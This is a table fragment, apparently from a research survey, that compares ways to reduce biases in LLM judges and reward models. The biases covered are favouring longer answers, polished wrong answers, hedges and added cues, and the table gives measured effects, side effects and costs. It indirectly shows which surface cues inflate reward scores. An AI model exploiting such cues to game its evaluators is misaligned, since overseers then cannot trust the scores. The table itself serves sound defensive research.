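| Opponent answers of similar length | Judge's win rates came within 1.2 points of people's (Hu and colleagues) | Untested | The opponent may write worse when it has to hit a word count | New opponent answers and verdicts |
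| Local regression on reward scores | Correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 (Huang and colleagues) | Untested | Removes credit when longer answers really are better | 30 seconds for 300,000 scores |
| Subtracting surface quality | Not separated from other cues | Untested | GPT-4 lost 4.5 points on natural LLMBar pairs | A second score for each answer |
| Training on polished wrong answers | Reward model went from 7 to 14 correct out of 17 (Park and colleagues) | Untested for hedges and boosters | Small loss on ordinary chat pairs | Training data and access to the model's weights |
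| Training on answers with added cues | Disagreement with people fell by 3.4 points (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Measured only within a 12-bias average, which improved (*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*) | Overcorrection on lists and sycophancy; lower accuracy on JudgeBench | Training data and access to the model's weights |
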